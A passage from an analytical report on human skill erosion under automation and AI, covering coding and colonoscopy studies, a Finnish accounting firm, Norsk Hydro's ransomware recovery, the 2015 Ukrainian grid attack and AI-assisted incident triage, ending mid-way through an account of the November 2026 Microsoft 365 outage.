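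This is fairly clear evidence of a failure to learn a skill rather than the loss of one, because nobody knew Trio beforehand. The switch from programming to a quiz is also a poor explanation, because both groups made it. Motivation is harder to rule out. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid a flat fee, and the participants had no job that required Trio. Some AI users said afterwards that they had been lazy or wished they had been more attentive.

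This happens to experienced programmers too. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but by the paper's figures more than half had been programming for at least seven years. An experienced engineer still has to learn each new piece of equipment, like the operator who kept her general skill while her plant changed.

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked.

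| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
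| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked about concepts or wanted explanations did about as well as those without AI. Only the last group, which had two members, did clearly better. The programmers chose how to work, so the table can't show that asking for explanations protects learning. Those who kept asking the AI to fix their code were the slowest and scored lowest, perhaps because they were struggling from the start. Typing out the AI's code by hand looks doubtful as an easy remedy, because programmers who did so scored no better than those who pasted it.

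Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping the control group from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second, despite explicit warnings. They then switched recruitment platforms and checked the screen recordings. Liu's trials call for some caution too, because the researchers asked online participants not to use outside help, and some may have ignored the request. If so, the true gap could be larger or smaller than reported, depending on which group cheated more.

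Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz minutes after the tasks, and they note that people normally build skills over months or years. They expect AI agents, which do more of the work unprompted, to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Endoscopists on days without AI

Doctors who perform colonoscopies provide evidence about people who already had the skill and used AI for months. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera, looking in particular for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

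Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks possible polyps on the screen. For a separate trial, it switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors alternated between working with and without it. The researchers looked back at colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI was introduced. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

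Before they started using the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

These doctors had clearly acquired the skill, so something else must explain the drop. But the AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Adjusting for age and sex doesn't remove every difference between the patients, and it doesn't account for the workload. Budzyń and colleagues also had no data on how long the doctors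 spent looking while they withdrew the camera, so they can't tell whether busier doctors hurried.

With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. A change in patients or workload could explain this, since it would lower detection both with and without the AI. Deskilling could also explain it if the AI made up for only half of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues favor deskilling, and point out that it would undermine many trials of AI in colonoscopy, because the control groups may consist of doctors whose skills AI has already weakened. The three percentages fit either explanation, and the drop on AI days could itself be chance.

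Detection rates fell most where they had been highest. One centre's rate fell 12 percentage points from 39.7%, while the rates at the two centres that started at around 22% fell much less. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Perhaps the best performers had the most skill to lose, but an unusually high rate over three months also tends to be followed by more ordinary rates, whether or not anyone introduces an AI.

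The drop may also matter less to patients than it appears. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and they found six cancers before and eight after. Both are rare, so the study could have missed a real difference.

Published responses mostly disputed what the drop means. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call it skill reallocation. They argue that doctors who can rely on the AI to spot polyps turn their attention to other tasks, such as seeing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this harmless as long as the institution preserves the abilities that people need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the study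 didn't measure those other tasks, so nobody knows whether the doctors got better at them. Even if they did, they would still be a weaker fallback for spotting polyps, because they find fewer adenomas when the AI is off.

Another letter, by Levartovsky and Kopylov, brought up serrated lesions, polyps that look different from adenomas and that the detection rate did not include. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the loss might be greater for these lesions because they take more mental effort to detect. They also called their study "hypothesis-generating" and said researchers still had to determine whether the effect was real.

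If it is, the cause may be inattention rather than lost ability. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A doctor who uses the AI only on some days could easily carry the habit of waiting for its markers into the other days. A reminder to search actively might then help more than a training course, but we can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

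### When the AI went away for good

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. Mori worked on both studies. In this one, 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they had it, and after it was removed. The researchers planned the study in advance and measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

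| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. They seem to have kept part of the gain, but the remaining gain almost disappears once the analysis allows for differences between endoscopists, three of whom did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the less experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was taken away were 1.03 times the odds before it was introduced (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced group, they were 0.93 times the earlier odds (0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding figure in the Polish study was 0.69, below both intervals. The Norwegian study did not detect a loss, and its results make one as large as the Polish loss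 look unlikely, at least for polyps of this size.

The last condition matters because the two studies counted different things. The Polish rate included adenomas of any size. If AI mainly weakens people's ability to spot tiny growths, detection would fall in Poland and hold steady in Norway. That would also explain why the number of advanced adenomas in Poland held steady.

Pedersen and colleagues offer a different explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so the effect may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. That would be more reassuring for a hospital that withdraws its AI permanently than for one whose AI fails for a day. The Norwegian result is also an average over a whole phase, in which most of the doctors performed dozens or hundreds of colonoscopies. It could therefore hide poor performance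 in the first few days without AI, which the study did not measure separately.

The study also had no group that worked without AI throughout. For the less experienced doctors, the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, and they would normally have improved in that time. Steady results could therefore hide a loss of skill that ordinary learning made up for. This is less of a problem for the experienced doctors, who had less left to learn.

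A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years after their hospital introduced AI. Pedersen and colleagues report that detection without AI did not decline, and improved among doctors who were already good at it. They add the same caution about ordinary learning. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, agrees that deskilling may be less of an issue there, but points out that the doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the AI as with it. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, the AI makes some work worse while it is running, which is a separate problem from what happens after it stops.

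*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. It lists changes over time, season and patient mix as other possible explanations for its result. Taken with the Norwegian and Japanese results, this leaves a modest case that AI erodes experienced endoscopists' skill within months, but no good estimate of how much skill they lose.

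### Programmers who lost ChatGPT

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked, which created an accidental experiment. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code after they lost access. Experienced programmers became slightly slower at routine tasks.

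This result is the opposite of what simple dependence on AI would lead us to expect, since the less experienced might be expected to suffer most. Perhaps they had been losing time on poor suggestions that they couldn't judge. But ChatGPT had been public for only about four months, so few people could have lost much skill by then. Working speed is also a poor measure of ability. An experienced programmer may slow down on routine work simply because she now has to type it herself.

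None of these studies tested experienced engineers without AI after they had used it for months. The Italian programmers had used ChatGPT for a few months at most, and nobody tested their skills directly. Many of Shen and Tamkin's participants were experienced, but they used the AI for about half an hour on a library they had never seen. The endoscopists are the closest match in experience and exposure to AI, but spotting a polyp on a screen is different work from diagnosing a failing cooling system.

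## Organisations that had to work without their automation

The endoscopy studies measured how individual doctors work without AI. An organisation that loses its automation must also serve clients, meet deadlines and learn a new system, though its staff can help each other. Researchers rarely see this, because few firms replace good automation with something less capable, and fewer still want to talk about it. The best-documented case is a Finnish accounting firm with almost 1,000 employees.

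*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first reported the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) returned to it with more interviews. The researchers found the case by chance when they were asking accountants about automation in general and three of them said they were struggling with a task that software used to do. They eventually held 25 interviews with 16 people, including two from the software's supplier, and gave everyone a pseudonym.

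### Seven years of fixed-asset software

The task was fixed-asset accounting, which covers things a company keeps for years, such as buildings, cars and machines. Accountants spread the cost of each item over its useful life and call each year's share depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from what it reports for tax, and somebody has to track the difference.

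Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000. Its accounts spread this over ten years, at €10,000 a year. For tax, the company deducts a quarter of the remaining value each year, or €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second. The gap between the machine's value in the accounts and its value for tax is therefore €15,000 after one year and €23,750 after two. If nobody records the gap, the accounts and the tax reports stop matching, and the mistake gets harder to trace every year. The law gives little practical guidance on the tax forms, so accountants learn this work mainly by doing it.

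Before 2008, the firm's accountants did much of the depreciation accounting by hand. They made frequent errors and routinely dealt with the tax office. Then the firm bought specialised software. An accountant entered an asset's price and a depreciation method, and the software calculated the depreciation, recorded the differences and produced a report laid out like the tax office's own form. The supplier updated the software when the law changed.

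In 2015, managers wanted one standard accounting system for the whole firm and dropped the specialised software. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants returned to spreadsheets. The firm had used the specialised software for over a decade according to the 2018 paper, but for seven years according to the 2023 paper. The later figure is probably more reliable because the researchers had by then gone back to the team leader who introduced the software.

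### What the accountants could no longer do

While the firm was preparing the switch, the accountants asked for features in the new system but couldn't name everything the old software did. The planners left out the function that allocated the depreciation differences, which they took for a "luxury feature".

Nobody then did the allocation by hand, because the accountants didn't know it was necessary. The tax office and clients began asking why balance sheets didn't match. The two papers' estimates of how long this took range from some months to two years. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures at all. The firm hired consultants from its former supplier to trace the missing entries. Donna, one of the accountants, said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

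The accountants also had trouble with steps they did know about. Several times they didn't know how to calculate or report depreciation. Sue, who had 15 years at the firm and long experience with fixed assets, felt unsure how to do the task. When Carol, who ran the department, asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report.

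All four losses that can weaken a fallback appear in this case. Sue's trouble looks like skill decay. Amy joined around the time the software arrived and never learnt the finer points, which is non-acquisition. The accountants didn't keep up with changes in tax rules, and they stopped checking reports. The firm had made one accountant responsible for following the changes and teaching the others, but this person disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards.

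Some of the disruption would have happened even if everyone had kept in practice. Spreadsheets are slower than specialised software, so the workload would still have risen, and accountants would still have made mistakes, as they did before 2008. But slow tools don't explain why nobody knew to allocate the differences.

### The feedback loops

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues turned the interviews into a diagram of causes and effects. A plus on an arrow means that more of one thing leads to more of the next, and a minus means that it leads to less. Some arrows form loops. A loop with an odd number of minuses is called balancing because it counteracts a change, while one with an even number is called reinforcing because it amplifies a change.

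The diagram starts from the burden of the work. Accountants can reduce this burden by doing the work attentively, because it becomes easier as they get better at it. They can also hand the work to software, which brings relief immediately. Each response forms a balancing loop, and the two loops compete. The researchers compare the choice to drinking coffee when you are tired instead of sleeping properly. Coffee works faster, but you may come to depend on it.

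Reliance on software also has a side effect, which creates a reinforcing loop:

1. Accountants rely on the software, nothing goes wrong, and they become complacent (+).
2. Complacent accountants engage less with the work (−).
3. Accountants who engage less lose their skill or never gain it (+).
4. With less skill, they would find the work a greater burden if they had to do it themselves (−).
5. A greater burden gives them more reason to rely on the software (+).

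The researchers' term for engagement is "mindful conduction". It has three parts, and the software made each of them seem unnecessary.

| Part of the work | What the software provided | What the accountants did |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the activity | It carried out the steps and could display an explanation of each one | They rarely opened the explanations |
| Upkeep of competence | The supplier built changes in the law into updates | Amy often stopped listening during internal training |
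| Checking of output | It produced finished reports and suggested replies to the tax office | They sent reports off unexamined, and Mary pasted in the replies |

The explanations were meant to help users follow what the software was doing. The researchers think they also encouraged reliance, because accountants who could always look something up felt no need to learn it. John, the team leader, later said the team should have used the explanations more.

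Management is part of a longer reinforcing loop. When accountants rely on the software, they have time for other work and the firm performs better. Managers then see no reason to insist on training, so the accountants engage even less. At this firm, only the accountant responsible for the rules had to attend outside courses. Managers encouraged the others to go, and nobody assessed their skills.

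The diagram has no numbers, so it can't show how fast skill disappears or whether there is a tipping point. The link from burden back to reliance also seems weak for the years when the software was running, because the accountants didn't feel the extra burden then and had already handed over nearly everything. That link fits the period after 2015 better, when they pleaded with managers to automate the work again.

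The evidence for the loops is also thin. The researchers relied on people's memories of earlier years, and only four interviewees had experienced the loss themselves. They later showed the diagram to four people at two other accounting companies, who found it clear and relevant. This suggests the problem is familiar elsewhere, but it doesn't test whether one step causes the next.

### Why nobody noticed

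While the software was running, reports contained fewer errors, the tax office asked fewer questions, and the software supplied answers to many of the remaining questions. Penttinen called the system "too perfect" in an interview with Athow (2025), published as *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating…*. The managers expected the accountants to understand their own reports, and because the reports were correct, the managers had no reason to doubt that they did.

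The accountants had more evidence of the skill loss than the managers did. Amy recalled that "you give up thinking about things for yourself", and Sue said there had been no danger because the software worked. They knew they were thinking less but didn't see it as a problem. Gaps in their knowledge were much harder for them to notice, because they never needed that knowledge to use the software.

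Macnamara, Berber and colleagues argue in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development without performers' awareness?* (2024) that AI could hide skill decay in much the same way. An expert who stops doing a task knows she is out of practice, but one who does it every day with AI may mistake the good results for proof of her own skill. A surgeon could perform many successful operations with AI without finding out whether she can still choose the right technique on her own. AI can also make learners feel that they understand more than they do.

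Macnamara and colleagues proposed a theory but ran no experiment, and in 2024 they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. They cite Casner's study of pilots as evidence that automation causes major declines in cognitive skill, but the study can't show this because it has no earlier tests of the pilots to compare with. The later Polish endoscopy study can't show whether the doctors noticed any change in themselves. To test the theory, researchers could ask people to predict how well they will do without AI and compare the predictions with the results.

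The accounting case only partly supports the theory. Nobody asked the accountants to rate their skills before they lost the software, and their later recollections may reflect what they had since learnt about the problem.

### Relearning the work

The accountants first tried to work out what the software had been doing. They could still open old client records in it, and they reconstructed its calculations by copying its forms into spreadsheets, which solved some of the simpler cases. They also studied tax rules and the software's manual, asked colleagues in other departments, and bought help from the supplier for the hardest cases. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent accountants to courses at the Chamber of Commerce, this time making attendance compulsory. The accountants wrote their own manuals so that the knowledge wouldn't depend on one person again.

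By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues saw a clear improvement. Mary said she no longer had to keep checking the instructions. No one measured the accountants' skill, so it isn't clear whether they regained their earlier level. Still, the recovery looks far quicker than the centuries in Park and colleagues' model of a society that delegates to AI for a decade. It was slower than the three months in the simple model of practice and forgetting, which assumes that people still know what the job involves.

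Relearning the work also had drawbacks. Sue had mostly done basic accounting, but now spent most of her time on fixed assets, which she disliked. Neither paper compares the cost of retraining and consultants with the time the software had saved over seven years, so the firm may still have benefited overall from automating. John said profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was the right choice, although he was glad the team understood the work again.

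The accountants' software followed fixed rules and was not a modern AI, though the researchers call it cognitive automation, a term that also covers systems that learn from data. It was built around tax law, and its calculations could be followed in a spreadsheet. An AI that has learnt to rank alarms from past incidents may have no such rules to recover, which could make relearning harder. But the accountants' software made almost no mistakes. Staff who catch an AI making errors have more reason to keep checking it, so they might lose less skill.

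One firm also can't show how common the problem is. Researchers heard about this one because the switch went badly. Other firms may have dropped similar software without trouble, and nobody would have written a paper about them.

### Norsk Hydro without its computers

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, had to switch to manual work without warning. On 19 March 2019, attackers infected its network with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. After about two hours, a worker in Hungary realised what was happening, followed a written security procedure and took the company's whole network offline, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*. Hydro refused to pay and rebuilt its systems.

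Hydro kept most of its production going after the cyber-attack. Four business areas produced at close to normal levels, though with a lot of extra manual work, according to the company's own account, *2019: Cyber-attack on Hydro*. Its Norwegian smelters were running largely by hand the day after the attack, according to *Nordic metals firm Hydro restoring systems after cyber attack* (Adomaitis and Solsvik, 2019). The company's factories were not directly connected to the office network, so most could keep operating for a while.

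Extruded Solutions was the worst-hit business. It makes parts such as window frames by pushing heated aluminium through shaped tools called dies. At its plant in Cressona, Pennsylvania, workers normally used software to see what to make and which of more than 50,000 dies to use. Staff no longer had the customers' orders, so they phoned to ask for them again, printed them using old computers from a storeroom, and had salespeople carry the printouts to the factory floor.

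A plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium continued almost as normal. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons* explains that the plant's sales manager didn't trust the IT system, so he printed all the orders every Monday and kept them in a ring binder.

At both plants, the workers could still make the parts once they knew which ones to make, whereas the accountants in Finland had their clients' data but didn't know what to do with it. An organisation that loses only its AI will usually be closer to the accountants' position. If its operators have all the instrument readings but can't interpret them, a ring binder won't help.

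Hydro had detailed plans for a cyberattack and had practised for one. But Halvor Molland, its head of communication, told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that the company had automated some machines so thoroughly that nobody in the workforce had ever run them by hand. Retired employees, who still knew how because they had worked there before the automation, came back and offered to help.

Other accounts describe less technical help. Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, says that the retirees knew the old paper system. The article appeared on the website of Microsoft, which Hydro had called in to help it recover. BloombergQuint reported that pensioners at a plant in Magnor printed and sorted orders. These accounts may describe different plants. Newspapers ran headlines saying that pensioners had saved the company, but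 Molland himself would not claim that much.

For some machines, Hydro had reached the stage Bainbridge warned about, where the workforce no longer includes former manual operators. But some of those operators were still able and willing to come back. A company can't count on this for long, because people who retire after a career spent with automated machines won't have the manual skills.

Molland said that Hydro had in some cases automated too much, removing "a few too many buttons" from its machinery, and had learnt that it makes sense to put some manual controls back. Those controls will be of limited use unless people also practise with them. Manual work kept much of the company running, but the attack still cost Hydro more than 800 million Norwegian kroner.

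### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to more than 225,000 people. At one company, Kyivoblenergo, they disconnected 30 substations, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). Substations connect power lines of different voltages and contain breakers, large switches that can cut off a line. Operators normally controlled the breakers through a central computer system, but the attackers had also damaged some of the digital controls needed to restart the system remotely.

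Crews went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand. Power was back everywhere within three to six hours. SANS, which trains security specialists, praised the operators but warned that power companies more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their networks this way.

The fallback worked partly because of the equipment. Behr and Sobczak (2016) report that the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era, which the crews could operate when the computers failed. The crews also had to know where to go and which breakers to close. They may have kept this knowledge through ordinary work at the substations, but the published accounts don't record how often they had practised. If the companies had removed the old controls when modernising the substations, even a skilled crew could have done little.

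The companies' affected sites were still working under constraints more than two months after the power was restored, NDTV reported, citing an official American account of the attack. Running a grid without central control is slower and riskier, and doing it successfully for a few hours doesn't show that crews could do it safely for months.

The crews also had an unusually clear task. The power was out because breakers were open, and closing them restored it. An operator facing sixty alarms without the AI, by contrast, has to work out what has gone wrong before she can fix anything.

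## Incident triage without AI

AI tools increasingly diagnose faults in online services such as email and web shops. The engineers who run these services take turns being on call, and an alarm wakes them if something breaks at night.

Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, describes AI tools that inspect alerts, form hypotheses, query telemetry (the measurements a running system sends out), look for recent software releases that might explain the problem, and sometimes apply the fix themselves. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* adds that they summarise the responders' chat and analyse unfamiliar code. According to the consultancy Great Circle, hardly anyone sold such tools two years ago and now every vendor has one.

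All three accounts warn that engineers may lose skills, and all involve people who sell related products or services. Kalache works at Rootly, which sells incident-response software and partners with Uptime Labs, which sells simulated incidents. InfoQ reports on a discussion that Uptime Labs promoted at its own event, and Great Circle sells advice on managing incidents.

### The steps of triage

Triage has roughly seven steps. The last column of the table is an inference about what an engineer loses first when the AI does the work.

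| Step | What AI tools do | What a person needs to know without them | What probably fades first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the signal | Inspect alerts and group them | What the service looks like when it is healthy | The usual daily and weekly pattern |
| Judge how serious it is | Summarise the effects so far | Who depends on the service, and how soon they will suffer | Who depends on it now |
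| Set the scope | Query many parts of the system at once | How the parts connect, and which ones should be fine | Connections that are new since she last looked |
| Form rival explanations | Propose causes and match them to recent releases | How the system has failed before, and what has changed | Recent changes, then the habit of considering a second cause |
| Choose the query that separates them | Run queries and read logs | What each explanation predicts | The choice of query, well before the commands for running it |
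| Contain the damage | Suggest or carry out a fix | Which actions she can undo, and which could make things worse | The side effects of each action |
| Decide whom to call | Brief the people who join | Who built the faulty part, and who may approve a risky step | Who is responsible for it now |

Neither Kalache nor InfoQ lists judging severity or deciding whom to call as a function of the tools, but a tool that summarises an incident influences both decisions.

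According to Great Circle, an engineer who stops deploying and repairing a service by hand soon has an outdated picture of it, perhaps within six months. Later, she also gets worse at debugging methodically and at sensing which oddities are worth pursuing. This is a consultant's judgement, offered without measurements, but it is consistent with the airline pilots' trouble in keeping track of where they were.

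The early loss can happen even if a company never uses AI during incidents. Engineers learn what a healthy service looks like by doing routine work, so handing over that work is enough to cause the loss. Great Circle gives an example that predates AI. An auto-scaler, a program that adds servers when a service gets busy, usually works so well that engineers go a long time without thinking about scaling. One day it starts so many servers that their first requests overwhelm the database. The new servers fail before they are ready, and the auto-scaler keeps trying again. The engineers then have to work out why adding servers makes the service worse.

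The steps don't always come in this order. People often have to contain the damage before they understand it, and acting on the wrong explanation can be disastrous. Kalache cites TransAsia Airways Flight 235, in which one propeller stopped producing thrust soon after takeoff. The aircraft could have flown on the other engine, but the crew misidentified the problem and it crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. Kalache uses the crash to argue that software engineers need simulators too. The example is slightly awkward for his argument, because airline pilots already rehearse engine failures in simulators.

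### One slow website, with the AI and without it

In this invented example, a concert ticket website's pages normally load in 0.4 seconds. One Thursday at 14:05 they take three seconds, and forty alarms go off. The engineers have made two changes that day. They released a new seat map at 09:30 and switched on a live sales report for managers at 13:50.

The new seat map can overload the database on its own when tickets go on sale. It needs eight database look-ups per visit, up from four with the old one, and the database can handle 30,000 look-ups a minute. The new map worked for more than four hours at about 1,000 visits a minute, which takes 8,000 look-ups. But new tickets go on sale every Thursday at 14:00, when visits rise to 5,000 a minute and the map needs 40,000. The report looks like the cause because the trouble began a quarter of an hour after it went live, but it adds only 2,000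 look-ups a minute, however many visitors there are.

| Changes in place | Look-ups per minute, quiet morning | Look-ups per minute, Thursday sale |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Sales report only | 6,000 | 22,000 |
| New seat map only | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Both | 10,000 | 42,000 |

The seat map is the cause, and the quiet morning hid it.

When the AI is running, the engineer on call gets one incident instead of forty alarms. The AI compares the day with earlier Thursdays and finds that the number of visits is normal, but look-ups per visit have been twice the usual number since 09:30. It recommends restoring the old seat map. The engineer reads this at 14:08 and agrees, and the site recovers at 14:20. She has handled the incident well but may still not know that tickets go on sale on Thursdays.

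If the AI is off, the engineer has the same charts but has to decide herself which to open. She finds that pages that don't use the database load normally, which narrows the search. The problem is serious because people are trying to buy tickets at that moment. She can think of four explanations: the report, the seat map, an unusually large crowd, and a failing database.

All four explanations fit the time the slowdown began, so she needs to check something that would differ between them. Three charts would be enough. An unusual crowd would mean more visits than last Thursday. A failing database would complete fewer than 30,000 look-ups a minute. A report heavy enough to cause the slowdown would have produced a large jump at 13:50, before the sale began, and the seat map would have doubled the look-ups per visit at 09:30.

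A practised engineer finds the fault quickly because she already knows two things. She expects the Thursday rush, so she looks for a fault that a rush would expose. She also remembers that a colleague tried the same report during last week's sale without trouble. She checks the look-ups per visit, asks the developer whether it is safe to restore the old seat map, and has the site working by 14:30.

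An engineer who knows neither of these things switches off the report at 14:10, a sensible first move because it is quick and easy to undo. The load falls from 42,000 look-ups to 40,000, and the site stays slow. She still thinks the seat map is fine because it worked all morning. She suspects the database and restarts it at 14:40, but the waiting visitors immediately overload it again. At 15:10 a database specialist notices the doubled look-ups, and the site recovers at 15:25.

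The second engineer took 55 minutes longer with the same instruments. She could have run every query the first engineer ran, but she didn't know what a normal Thursday looks like or what had happened the week before. The AI needs this information too. If nobody recorded last week's trial or the time of the sale, it may also conclude that the report was the cause.

### How much a diagnosis from the AI helps

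InfoQ mentions research on this question that Reed, the incident manager at Chime, had discussed. In that research, people did substantially better with AI than without it when its diagnosis was correct, but a wrong diagnosis could leave them significantly worse off than with no AI. InfoQ doesn't name the research or give figures, so this is weak evidence about the size of either effect, though the pattern is plausible.

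Suppose a correct diagnosis saves *G* minutes, a wrong one costs *L* minutes, and the AI is right in a share *p* of incidents. It then saves time on average if

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If, for example, a correct AI diagnosis saves 20 minutes and a wrong one adds 60, the AI has to be right more than 75% of the time to save time on average. It might easily exceed that for common failures but fall well short for rare ones. An AI that is right 90% of the time overall could therefore slow people down in the incidents where they most need help.

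The time lost to a wrong diagnosis also depends on the engineers' skill. If they can spot the mistake in ten minutes, *L* falls to 10 and the AI only has to be right a third of the time. Manual skill is therefore useful even when the AI is running.

Spotting the mistake may be hard because engineers often join the investigation only after the AI has done the first part. InfoQ describes this as a loss of context, the same problem that Bainbridge saw in plant operators. Kalache suggests that engineers ask the AI to explain its steps and evidence, but he doesn't think this can replace practice and compares it to learning tennis by watching Serena Williams. He may be too pessimistic about explanations, which seemed to help some programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

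### Why repair times can improve while readiness falls

Many companies judge their incident response by mean time to repair, the average time it takes to fix a failure. Kalache predicts that AI will lower this average for most incidents, while complex ones will take much longer because engineers will no longer know their systems well. He gives no data for this forecast, but the invented numbers in the table illustrate how both could happen.

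| | Before the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90 routine incidents a year | 30 minutes each | 5 minutes each |
| 10 hard incidents a year | 240 minutes each | 360 minutes each |
| Average repair time | 51 minutes | 40.5 minutes |
| Incidents that engineers handle | 100 | 10 |

The average falls by a fifth even though each hard incident takes two hours longer. It would return to 51 minutes only if the hard incidents took 465 minutes each, nearly twice as long as before the AI. A company that reports the median would see it fall from 30 minutes to 5, however long the hard incidents took.

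The routine incidents make up most of the average in this table, so fixing them faster improves it. They also gave the engineers 90% of their practice, on problems where a mistake did little harm.

The company may still be better off, because its services are down for 67.5 hours a year instead of 85. That is a gain if every hour of downtime does equal harm. But a hard incident is more likely than an easy one to take down the whole service or to happen when the AI is also unavailable.

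Leaving the AI's incidents out of the statistics creates the opposite problem. The average would then jump from 51 minutes to 360, but most of that jump would not reflect lost skill, since the average would have risen to 240 even if the engineers had forgotten nothing. Comparing hard incidents only with earlier hard incidents is fairer, but ten a year is a small sample, and an improving AI keeps removing the easier ones from it. To find out whether the engineers have become slower, a company has to give them comparable problems without the AI, for example in a simulated outage.

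AI could also increase the number of incidents. InfoQ points out that this number depends on how many changes engineers make and how likely each change is to cause a failure. If AI helps them make three times as many changes, and each is half as likely to fail, there will be 50% more incidents. But if AI also resolves nine out of ten of them, people will handle only 15 incidents for every 100 they used to handle, so the increase won't restore much practice.

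### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft 365, a set of office programs that includes email, failed for nearly 24 hours. While engineers were still trying to fix it, Hindustan Times asked whether companies were losing the knowledge to repair their own systems. Several technology executives told the newspaper about "comprehension debt", which builds up when a system changes faster than people can understand it. Govind Rammurthy, head of the security company eScan, said that if AI writes code faster than engineers can review it, nobody may understand the system well enough to diagnose an unusual failure quickly.

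The executives spoke before Microsoft had explained the underlying cause, and its explanation changed several times. The company first blamed "elevated load" and hours later said that traffic hadn't risen, as Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* recounts. On 13 November it blamed a fault from an earlier network capacity upgrade that a recent network change had exposed. It added that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents were involved, according to ABP Live's *Microsoft Says Network Upgrade Glitch Caused Outlook, Teams Outage* (2026).

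Microsoft's final account, *Post Incident Report* (2026), published on 20 November, traces the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers, which handle incoming connections for Exchange Online. Three ordinary conditions together exposed the defect. Maintenance had reduced the number of servers, traffic from the chat and meeting program Teams had moved onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Even basic facts can be unsettled after an incident, such as why nearly 14% of the servers were missing. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), had earlier attributed their absence to an unrelated issue from the day before.

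The times in the table come from three summaries of Microsoft's report: El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

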